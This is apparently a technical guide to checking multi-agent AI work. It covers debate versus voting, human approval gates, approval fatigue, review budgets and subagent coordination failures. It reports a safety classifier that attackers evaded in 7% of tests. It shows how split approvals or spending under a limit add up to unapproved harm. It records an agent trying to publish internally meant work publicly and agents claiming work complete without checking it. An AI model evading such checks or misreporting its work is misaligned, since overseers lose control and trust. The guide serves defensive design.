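In a debate, agents read each other's answers and arguments and then revise their own, often over several rounds. This lets an agent with decisive evidence persuade others who would have outvoted it. But an agent that is confident and wrong can also persuade the others. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that debating agents can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure.

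Knowing who wrote an answer adds to the pressure. Song's *Cross-Context Review* cites a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that removed the labels showing who wrote each answer. For one model, the gap between its tendency to follow other agents and its tendency to stick to its own answer fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

Debates often look effective because they are compared with a single agent. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to having several answers rather than to discussing them. A majority vote without discussion raised one model's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%.

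*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate among three small-model agents with a majority vote over nine independent answers from a single model. The two methods generated nearly the same amount of text. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, but it had no advantage over the vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents had to reread each other's arguments.

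*MADIAVE* (2025) found a small advantage for debate in identifying product features that are not stated outright. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, two agents debating for five rounds reached 87.91%, a majority vote reached 86.69% and single answers averaged 85.68%. Larger groups that debated for two rounds scored between 85.22% and 86.77%, which was not a clear improvement on the vote. Comparing methods at an equal number of calls also favours debate, because debate calls process more text. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

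For short answers, voting is the better default. Debate may still help when the agents run on different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Most corrections came in the first exchange, so further rounds probably add little.

These experiments mostly concern questions with short answers, and a vote is less useful for deciding whether a particular finding is real. For that, an orchestrator could collect every reviewer's verdict before sharing any of them, hide the reviewers' names, and let them exchange evidence once. If they still disagree and a test could settle the question, running it is better than another round. For example, if they disagree about whether a customer can be refunded twice, sending two refund requests at the same time would quickly show whether it happens.

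## Human approval before consequential actions

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows it. Gates take up people's time, so a developer has to decide which actions need one. The case for a gate is stronger when an agent sends refunds to real customers, where a mistake loses real money, than when a reviewer agent tests refund code on a separate copy of the program.

### Which actions are consequential

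Four questions identify most of them:

- Can anyone undo it?
- Whom does it affect?
- How much can it cost?
- Does it leave the system, for example by reaching a customer or another company?

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it affects | Possible cost | Leaves the system? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Yes | The user | Almost none | No | None |
| Merge code into main | Usually, until the release | Other developers, later all users | Low to very high | Only on release | Depends on what the code does |
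| Pay an invoice | Only if the recipient agrees | The company and the supplier | The amount paid | Yes | Above a set amount |
| Email a customer | No | The customer | Low to high | Yes | Usually |
| Delete records | Only with a backup | Everyone who needs them | Up to the value of the records | No | Yes, unless a tested backup exists |

One bad answer can cause a permanent loss. A deletion stays inside the system and costs no money, but the deleted data can't be recovered without a backup.

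OpenRouter's *Tool Approval & State Persistence* gives emails, payments and deletions as examples of actions that should wait for a person's approval. LangChain suggests pausing before database changes, financial transactions and API calls (requests to other software). These lists are only a starting point, since API calls include both weather lookups and bank transfers.

A better rule depends on the details of each action. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its software kit for building agents, explains that a developer can give a tool a function that checks the arguments of each call to determine whether the call needs approval. Refunds under $50 could then go through while larger ones wait. An action's destination can matter as much as the amount involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload of code can be routine if it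 goes to a team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose an agent that handles a company's bills wants to pay an invoice for $4,200.

1. The agent proposes the payment as a tool call, with the recipient, bank account, amount and invoice number.
2. The software freezes the call. It saves those exact details and pauses the run without paying anything.
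3. A person sees the proposed payment, the evidence for it and the alternatives. The evidence might be the invoice, the original order and the bank account used for earlier payments. The alternatives might be to pay for only the goods that have arrived, or to ask the supplier about a difference.
4. The person approves or rejects the payment, or changes it. A changed amount makes a new action, which the software freezes again.
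5. The software runs the saved call. It doesn't ask the model to write the call again, because the new version might differ from the one the person approved.

OpenAI's kit handles most of this. It pauses the tool call, returns a list of pending requests, and continues from the saved state once someone approves or rejects them. A rejection can include a message to the model, such as "these are not the supplier's usual bank details". But in the guide's example program, the person sees only the agent's name, the tool and its arguments, followed by a yes-or-no question. The developer has to add the evidence and alternatives.

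Some convenience features let one approval cover several actions. OpenAI lets a person approve a tool for the rest of a run, so someone who does this for the $4,200 payment also approves a later payment of $42,000. When an agent operates a computer's screen, one approval can cover a sequence of mouse and keyboard actions.

The software also has to match each answer to the right request. If parallel branches of a LangGraph workflow request approval at the same time, LangChain advises pairing each answer with its request's identifier. Matching by order could apply the approval for a $40 refund to a deletion. *Agent interrupts* describes a protection against forged approvals in Genkit, another framework for building agents.

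### Expiry, changed circumstances and duplicates

LangChain explains that LangGraph can pause a workflow indefinitely while it waits for approval, and OpenAI lets developers store a paused run in a database and resume it later. This helps if the approver is away, but the evidence for the action gets old. OpenAI's guide describes no expiry time for pending requests, so the developer has to add one, perhaps a day for an invoice and a few minutes for a purchase of shares. An expired request should count as a rejection, and the agent can propose the action again with new evidence.

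Facts can also change between approval and execution. A program should check the important ones just before the action runs, and request approval again if any has changed.

| Approved action | Check just before it runs |
|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | The invoice is still unpaid and the bank details are the same |
| Merge a branch | The branch still ends at the commit the person reviewed |
| Delete 312 unused accounts | The list contains the same 312 accounts, and nobody has used them since |
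| Answer a customer's complaint | The customer has not written again |

The agent may have changed too. OpenAI recommends storing the version number of the developer's code with each long-pending task, so that the right version resumes it.

An action can run twice for several reasons. According to LangChain, LangGraph also reruns the code before the pause once a person approves, so a payment belongs after the pause. A program can crash after it pays but before it records the payment, then pay again when it restarts. Two agents may also propose paying the same invoice, and a busy person may approve both.

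Giving each intended payment one identifier, built from the supplier and invoice number, protects against all three if the payment service rejects repeated identifiers. An identifier for each request would not stop two agents from paying the same invoice, because their requests would have different identifiers.

The system should keep an audit record of the frozen action, the agent that proposed it, the evidence shown, the person who decided, the time, and what ran. If money reaches the wrong account, this record can show whether the person approved the wrong details or the software ran something else. The record also needs protection. OpenAI warns that a saved run includes the application's own data, so developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

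### When small approvals add up

Parallel agents can each ask for one part of a larger action. Suppose three agents move a company's customer records to a new database:

| Agent | Request | Why it seems safe |
|---|---|---|
| A | Copy the records to the new database | The old database stays as it is |
| B | Connect the website to the new database | Someone can switch it back |
| C | Delete the old database | The website no longer uses it |

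Each request is reasonable on its own. But if agent A's copy missed a tenth of the company's customer records, the three approved actions together permanently delete those records, which nobody approved. Agent B's change was reversible when someone approved it, but agent C's deletion made it irreversible.

Spending limits have the same weakness. If payments above $1,000 need a manager's approval, ten agents can each pay $900 without approval and spend $9,000 in total.

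A combined request prevents this by showing the whole action at once. The orchestrator collects the parts before any of them runs, and states their order, total cost and joint effect. Here it could ask for approval to replace the old database, connect the website only if both databases contain the same records, and delete the old one 30 days later. The approval covers this exact set of actions, so changing any of them requires a new approval for the whole set.

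Current frameworks partly support this. OpenAI's kit gathers all the requests pending at the end of a turn into one list, including those from agents that another agent has called as tools. But it lists the actions separately, so the developer has to work out their combined effect. The kit also lets approved calls continue while others wait, so in the example, agent C could delete the old database while agent A's copy was still awaiting a decision. The developer can avoid this by making the whole move a single tool call. Later requests won't be on the list, so a spending limit should apply to the running total for the task.

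Combined approval requests are longer and harder to check, and a person may approve a bad change without noticing it among 30 good ones. So it makes sense to combine only actions that depend on each other or share a limit, and to list the irreversible ones first.

### How carefully people check requests

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

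The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands, but people may also reject a plan because they want something different.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured.

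| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

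Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces, may have contributed. The testers may also have not understood the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in the result. Its article also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

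Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Having a person properly check every request would take too long. If parallel agents make 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, the person needs 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours. If only 20 of those requests are high-risk and need a person, checking them takes 40 minutes.

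### Code review at twice the volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changed at a software company that wanted its developers to produce more with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

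Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
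| Approval by a person without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer roughly doubled the number of pull requests they approved without comment, while still commenting on about three a month. A person can read code carefully and have nothing to say about it, but this pattern suggests that reviewers absorbed the extra work mainly by looking less closely.

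The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals don't count defects that nobody has noticed or that developers fixed in other ways. The fall in human review was also partly deliberate, because the company began approving some changes automatically near the end of the study. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

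Public projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people who ran fleets of agents on open-source AI projects had fewer than 30% of their pull requests reviewed by another person. In early 2024, before agents were common, the rate was about 50% for this group and about 80% for pull requests in general, so some of the gap predates the agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

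When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

### What expert review adds

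In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers and asked experts to decide whether the papers were good enough to publish. The agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers acted as conference reviewers and rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

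The agents had already sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws. In the second study, the agent tested a few ways to detect changed data and concluded that no method of that kind would work. The expert called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own final review had also objected that testing six hand-designed statistics could not establish this.

The experts also judged which flaws were fatal. The AI reviews listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents narrowed claims and added caveats when they needed different data or a new approach. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. An approval request should therefore include the reviewers' original verdicts as well as the agent's summary of them.

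This is limited evidence for human approval. The experts' decisions agreed with the agents' own reviews, which never recommended acceptance. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The experts also knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, but two research questions are too few to generalise from.

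### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The classification depends on what a system is for, so many coding and research agents will probably fall outside it.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it allows oversight to vary with the system's risk, autonomy and context.

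The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations and may include the system's operator.

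If two people each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 1% of them. If the second person follows the first, the rate stays at 10%. An approval gate that requires two signatures should therefore hide the first decision from the second person until they have made their own.

These duties do not apply yet. The original timetable would have brought all the Act's rules into application by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems:

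| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

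### Fewer gates, based on risk

The main argument for fewer approval requests is that people have limited attention. We can use the rates from Anthropic's experiment to estimate roughly how much a risk rule could miss and still be better than asking about everything. If a person catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% in the next 150, they catch an average of 8% over all 200. If the risk rule sends them only 20 requests and they catch 17% of the dangerous ones, the rule does better as long as it selects at least 47% of all dangerous actions.

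Catching 17% is still poor. Asking for fewer approvals helps only if people use the time they save to examine the evidence. An automated review can also remove obvious mistakes before a person looks.

In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default check on tool calls for many Claude Code users. It blocks calls that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

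Users can choose which work to check themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions at once without approving each command. He does check each of Claude's reviews of his colleagues' pull requests, because those reviews affect another team.

One argument against fewer gates is that the rule that selects them may wrongly label an action as low-risk, and then no person sees it. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and attackers may find ways around it. The company Apollo Research tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it and found that it missed 7% even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together, as in the database example, and a classifier that judges one call at a time may miss the combined effect.

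People who seldom see routine work may also lose track of what the agents are doing, which makes it harder to judge the few requests that reach them. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which code changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer examine.

The evidence favours risk-based gates over asking for approval of every action, but developers should check what the rule lets through. In the example with 200 requests a day, 180 would skip the gate. Reviewing ten of these at random would take 20 minutes, which brings the total to an hour a day with the 20 high-risk requests. Developers can also insert a few harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should reject, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and count how many the reviewers approve.

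## Arranging the checks within a budget

An orchestrator rarely has the time or money to run every check on every candidate, and human attention is usually the scarcest resource. The orchestrator has to decide which checks to run first, what to do when one fails, and how much of the budget to keep for the end.

### One process

The table puts the mechanisms in order for a task that several agents share.

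| Stage | What happens | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The orchestrator fixes the output format, the acceptance criteria, the time limits and, for code, the starting commit | The work does not start |
| Collection | A program lists every assigned part as returned, failed or late | A new attempt, or an entry for the missing part |
| Checks on parts | Programs check formats, links and narrow tests | The part goes back to its author |
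| Combination | Merge rules, version control, a vote or synthesis produce one result | The agent that made a conflicting change resolves it, or a person settles an open value |
| Checks on the whole | The full test suite, citation checks, mandatory criteria and reviewer agents | The faulty part goes back to its author |
| Approval | A person decides on any consequential action | Rejection, with a reason |
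| Release | A program confirms that the facts still hold and runs the action once | A new approval request |

Redundant attempts should go through the checks that use little of the budget before a vote or synthesis, so that a broken candidate can't win votes or distort the synthesis. When agents divide the work, the orchestrator should check the combined result as well as the parts, because parts that work on their own can fail when combined. If anything changes after a check, the orchestrator has to repeat that check on the new version.

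### Where a failed check sends the work

A failed check is useful only if it changes what happens next. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" as a kind of verification failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines discussions that ended in a wrong answer and names ignored corrections and unsuccessful recovery among the causes.

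| Destination | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The author | The check found a specific fault that the author can repair | A test shows that a customer can receive two refunds |
| A new attempt | The agent crashed, its approach is unsound, or repairs have failed | A report answers the wrong question |
| A person | The requirements conflict, or the decision needs someone's authority | The client asked for a figure that the contract forbids sharing |
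| No result | The budget has run out, or no candidate is acceptable | No source gives the number of buses in service |

The choice between repair and a new attempt depends partly on the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. Suppose a repair costs $1 and works half the time, while a new attempt costs $6 and works 40% of the time, with checking included in both prices. The expected cost of a success is then $2 by repair and $15 by a new attempt. If two repairs have already failed, a third may have only a 5% chance of working, which raises the expected cost by repair to $20, more than that of a new attempt.

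The number of rounds needs a limit because each one gives the verifier another chance to pass a wrong candidate. If a verifier passes 10% of wrong candidates and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of five wrong versions 41% of the time. When the limit is reached, the orchestrator can still return the parts that passed and list those that did not.

### The cheapest order

Suppose a candidate must pass every check, the checks are independent, and checking stops at the first rejection. The checks then use the least of the budget, on average, if they run in increasing order of the amount each uses divided by its rejection rate.

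To see why, take two neighbouring checks, A and B, with costs c and rejection rates r. Their expected cost is

A first: c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − r_B)c_A

A first is cheaper when r_A c_B is greater than r_B c_A, which is the same as

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

Swapping A and B doesn't affect any other check, because earlier checks have already run and later ones run only on candidates that pass both. So whenever a check with a higher ratio comes directly before one with a lower ratio, swapping them improves the order. Repeating these swaps puts the checks in rank order.

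| Check | Cost | Rejection rate | Cost ÷ rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | 1 | 20% | 5 |
| Test suite | 10 | 40% | 25 |
| Reviewer agent | 30 | 30% | 100 |

In this order, the average cost per candidate is 1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 30 = 23.4. In reverse order, it is 30 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 ≈ 37.4. Both orders accept the same 33.6% of candidates.

The rule comes from factory inspection. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, 2004) describes it for manufactured items that must pass several tests, and extends the problem to items that the factory can rework after a failure.

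If the checks are measured in minutes and speed matters more than computation, the orchestrator can run all three at once. Checking an acceptable candidate then takes 30 minutes instead of 41, but every candidate, acceptable or not, uses 41 minutes of computing.

### When to depart from the cheapest order

Dependence between checks can change the order. Suppose reviewer A costs 10 and rejects 40% of candidates, reviewer B costs 12 and also rejects 40%, and a citation check costs 15 and rejects 30%. The rule puts them in that order. But if the reviewers run on the same model, B may reject only 5% of what A passes. B's ratio of cost to rejection rate is then 12 / 0.05 = 240, compared with 50 for the citation check. If the citation check still rejects 30% of what reaches it, moving it ahead of B lowers the average cost per candidate from 25.8 to 24.0. The rule should therefore use each check's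 rejection rate among candidates that have passed the earlier checks.

The rule also doesn't account for a check's accuracy. A program that rejected half of all candidates at random would have an excellent ratio and would go first. *Reliability diagnostic strategies for series systems under imperfect testing* (1987) deals with unreliable tests by adding the expected costs of false alarms and undetected faults to the cost of testing.

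The risk of severe harm can justify departing from the ranking. A scan for commands that delete files has to come before the test suite if running the tests would run those commands. A check for leaked passwords may reject only one candidate in a thousand, so it ranks near the end, and the orchestrator might skip it if the budget runs low. Checks for severe errors therefore need their own share of the budget.

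The possible harm also determines whether a check is worth its price. Suppose a check costs $1 per result, 5% of the results it examines are wrong, and it catches 60% of those. Every $100 spent on the check then stops three wrong results, at about $33 each. That is a low price for stopping a wrong $4,200 payment, but a high one for stopping errors in a draft that someone will rewrite anyway.

When work that fails a check will go back to its author, it can be better to run the remaining quick checks first, so the author gets a complete list of problems. Otherwise, a report with a wrong figure and a missing section may need two rounds of repair.

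Checks can also come between stages of the work. *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes* (Garey, 1972) studies where to place them in a factory so that it doesn't spend more on an item that is already faulty. Suppose an agent's task has three steps that each use 20 units of the budget, and each step goes wrong 20% of the time. A check uses 2 units and catches every fault, and work stops when a fault is found. Checking after each step uses 53.7 units on average, while checking only at the end uses 62. If steps go wrong only 2% of the time, checking after each one uses 64.7 units on average, which is more than a single check at the end.

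### What parallel coding agents cost

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, measured the costs and benefits of parallel work on 354 programming tasks from five benchmarks. They tested three products: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (running Kimi K3). Each product attempted every task once with a single agent and once with the option of starting subagents. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800 at standard prices.

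The task counts and some of the token figures below are calculated from the study's averages.

| Product | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved with subagents | Change in success rate | Total tokens, compared with working alone | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 146 | 154 | +2.3 points | 3.31× | 7.7 million → 24.1 million |
| Kimi Code | 155 | 136 | −5.4 points | 2.36× | 5.8 million → 15.5 million |
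| Claude Code | 164 | 122 | −11.9 points | 1.41× | 8.4 million → 16.0 million |

Chance could explain Codex's gain, but the losses of the other two are statistically significant. With only one run per task in each mode, results for individual tasks are uncertain. For example, Codex solved 71 of the 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each mode, but nine of the tasks it solved in one mode failed in the other, and vice versa.

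Subagents helped more on larger tasks. On the long-task benchmark that required the least code, they lowered the average share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points. On LoopsBench, which required the most code, they raised it by 4.3 points, and Claude Code solved six of 28 tasks with subagents, up from two without them.

Average running time rose for all three products. Subagents made a product at least 20% faster in only 46 (12.6%) of the 366 cases where it solved the task in both modes.

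The ratio of tokens is similar to Anthropic's. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which implies that the multi-agent systems used almost four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, so a fair comparison should give a single agent the same budget as a multi-agent system.

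### The seqtk run and the time for assembly

One Kimi Code run shows how parallel work can use up the time for checking. The agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. It could run the original program and read its documentation.

The main agent first wrote the code that all the commands would share. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. It then waited for them all to finish and assumed that they had two hours.

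Two subagents reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes. The main agent did nothing with their results because the other 18 were still working, and those 18 were cut off at the deadline. Five of the 18 had already written code to the shared folder. The program compiled, but it lacked some commands, including `seq`, which transforms sequences. It passed 92 of 440 tests.

The wait was clearly a mistake, though it doesn't explain all of the failure. Kimi Code passed an average of only 1.5% of tests on this benchmark alone and 1.7% with subagents, so its 21% on seqtk was well above its average.

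An orchestrator can avoid this mistake by working backwards from the deadline:

last time to accept new work = deadline − assembly − final checks − one round of repairs

If the main agent had reserved ten minutes for these steps, it would have stopped waiting at minute 30. It could then have collected the two finished results and any other code in the folder, compiled the program, and looked for missing commands. Subagents also need to know the earlier limit, because otherwise they may plan their work for the full 40 minutes.

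In a large batch, at least one result is likely to be late. If each of 20 subagents independently has a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that they all do is only 36%. It is therefore better to assign the essential parts first and check results as they arrive.

### Failures in coordination and cases where checks helped

Li and colleagues had two people independently read the records of each of the 1,062 runs that allowed subagents and compare them with the matching run without subagents. The readers identified 804 coordination failures in 650 of the runs.

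| Problem | Share of failures | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing files and settings | 33.2% | One agent overwrote a file meant for delivery (14.9%) |
| Managing agents after they started | 29.0% | A subagent stopped before it had finished (15.9%) |
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Too many subagents used up the budget (19.2%) |
| Passing on information | 9.3% | A retry started without the earlier findings (3.1%) |

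Some of these runs still succeeded. In one, Claude Code finished and checked its program, then began a ten-minute wait for a subagent it didn't need. The deadline passed before it could send its final answer, but the program passed all 39 tests.

Only about 5% of the failures directly concerned verification. In 17 cases a verifier did not return its result in time, in 18 the main agent declared the work complete without fully checking it, and in 7 the work changed after verification. In another 42 cases a subagent failed and the main agent neither retried the work nor took it over.

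Retries failed when the new agent had no more information than the previous one. In one Claude Code run, the main agent repeatedly gave a stalled design task to new subagents with the same instructions. Each one reread the same code, and after four attempts the run ended with a settings file but no program.

Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs, which they chose because subagents had improved the result or saved time. These pairs can therefore show how parallel work helps, but not how often it does.

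Independent validation helped when the evidence arrived early enough for the main agent to use it. In a set of security exercises, a subagent found that a method for recovering a secret key had to allow for a particular standard curve. The main agent corrected its method and passed every check, while the run without subagents failed. In another task, a subagent examined the original software and found the right rule for naming columns. The finished program passed every test, unlike the single agent's program.

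In other pairs, dividing or duplicating the work helped. Eight subagents handled supporting files and checks for a text-extraction program while the main agent wrote its core, which cut the time from 734 seconds to 468. In another task, Codex and a subagent each rebuilt the same game environment. Codex combined the better parts of both versions into a program that passed 292 of 391 tests, but its program from the run without subagents did not compile.

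### How errors spread under different arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four arrangements of several agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, decentralised agents debate each other, and hybrid agents do both.

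| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

In the revised paper, the last column estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), an article on Google's research site about an earlier version of the study, reported that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", but their final answers weren't wrong 17 times as often as a single agent's. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For the other three arrangements, the ratio is close to 1.

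The amplification figure also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of each system. But independent agents did worst overall, which is a reason to compare parallel outputs before joining them. This result doesn't apply to majority voting, because the independent arrangement didn't include a vote.

The type of task mattered more than the arrangement. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, a centralised system scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to help little when one agent already solved more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This was the study's most robust finding, and it suggests measuring a single agent first.

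Agents working in sequence can also pass on errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found substantial evidence. A check between the two stages could have sent the work back to the earlier agents.

Missing and weak checks were common in earlier systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 runs:

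| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The system stopped too early | 6.2% |
| It did not verify the result, or verified only part of it | 8.2% |
| It verified the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

Many of the checks were superficial. For instance, checking that code compiles doesn't show that it does what the user asked. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved one system's success rate by 15.6%. These three failures make up 23.5% of the total, compared with 5% in the study of coding agents, but that study counted only problems that arose from running agents in parallel.

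### What to log

An orchestrator needs records of its own checks to set their order and find out how often they are wrong. These records need more than error messages, because *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Judges often agreed that a run had failed but disagreed about the type of failure, so the records should include the evidence as well as the label.

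| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the candidate | Confirming that the released version is the one that passed |
| The check's instructions, model and version | Noticing when a change alters its error rates |
| The verdict and its evidence | Deciding later whether the verdict was right |
| The cost and time, including failed tries | Ranking the checks and setting time limits |
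| The sources and models behind the candidate | Finding shared errors |
| What the orchestrator did next | Finding rejections that had no effect |
| The true outcome, once someone has established it | Calculating false accepts and false rejects |

Krishnamaneni recommends using trusted labels to estimate error rates. People have to examine samples of both accepted and rejected work, because false rejects appear only in the rejected work.

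Suppose a reviewer agent has accepted 800 candidates and rejected 200. People examine 100 of the accepted ones at random and find that 5 are wrong, and examine 50 of the rejected ones and find that 10 are correct. Scaled up to all the candidates, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The false reject rate is 40 / 800 = 5%, and the false accept rate is 40 / 200 = 20%. Only 5% of the accepted work is wrong, but the reviewer accepts one in five wrong candidates. The estimate is rough, because 5 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share between about 2% and 11%.

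If checking stops at the first rejection, later checks run only on candidates that passed the earlier ones. Logs of normal operation therefore can't be used to tell whether a later check would have caught the same errors as the earlier ones. The orchestrator can find out by running every check on a small random sample of candidates, even after one check has rejected them. If the test suite rejects everything that the reviewer agent rejects, the reviewer uses part of the budget without catching any more errors.
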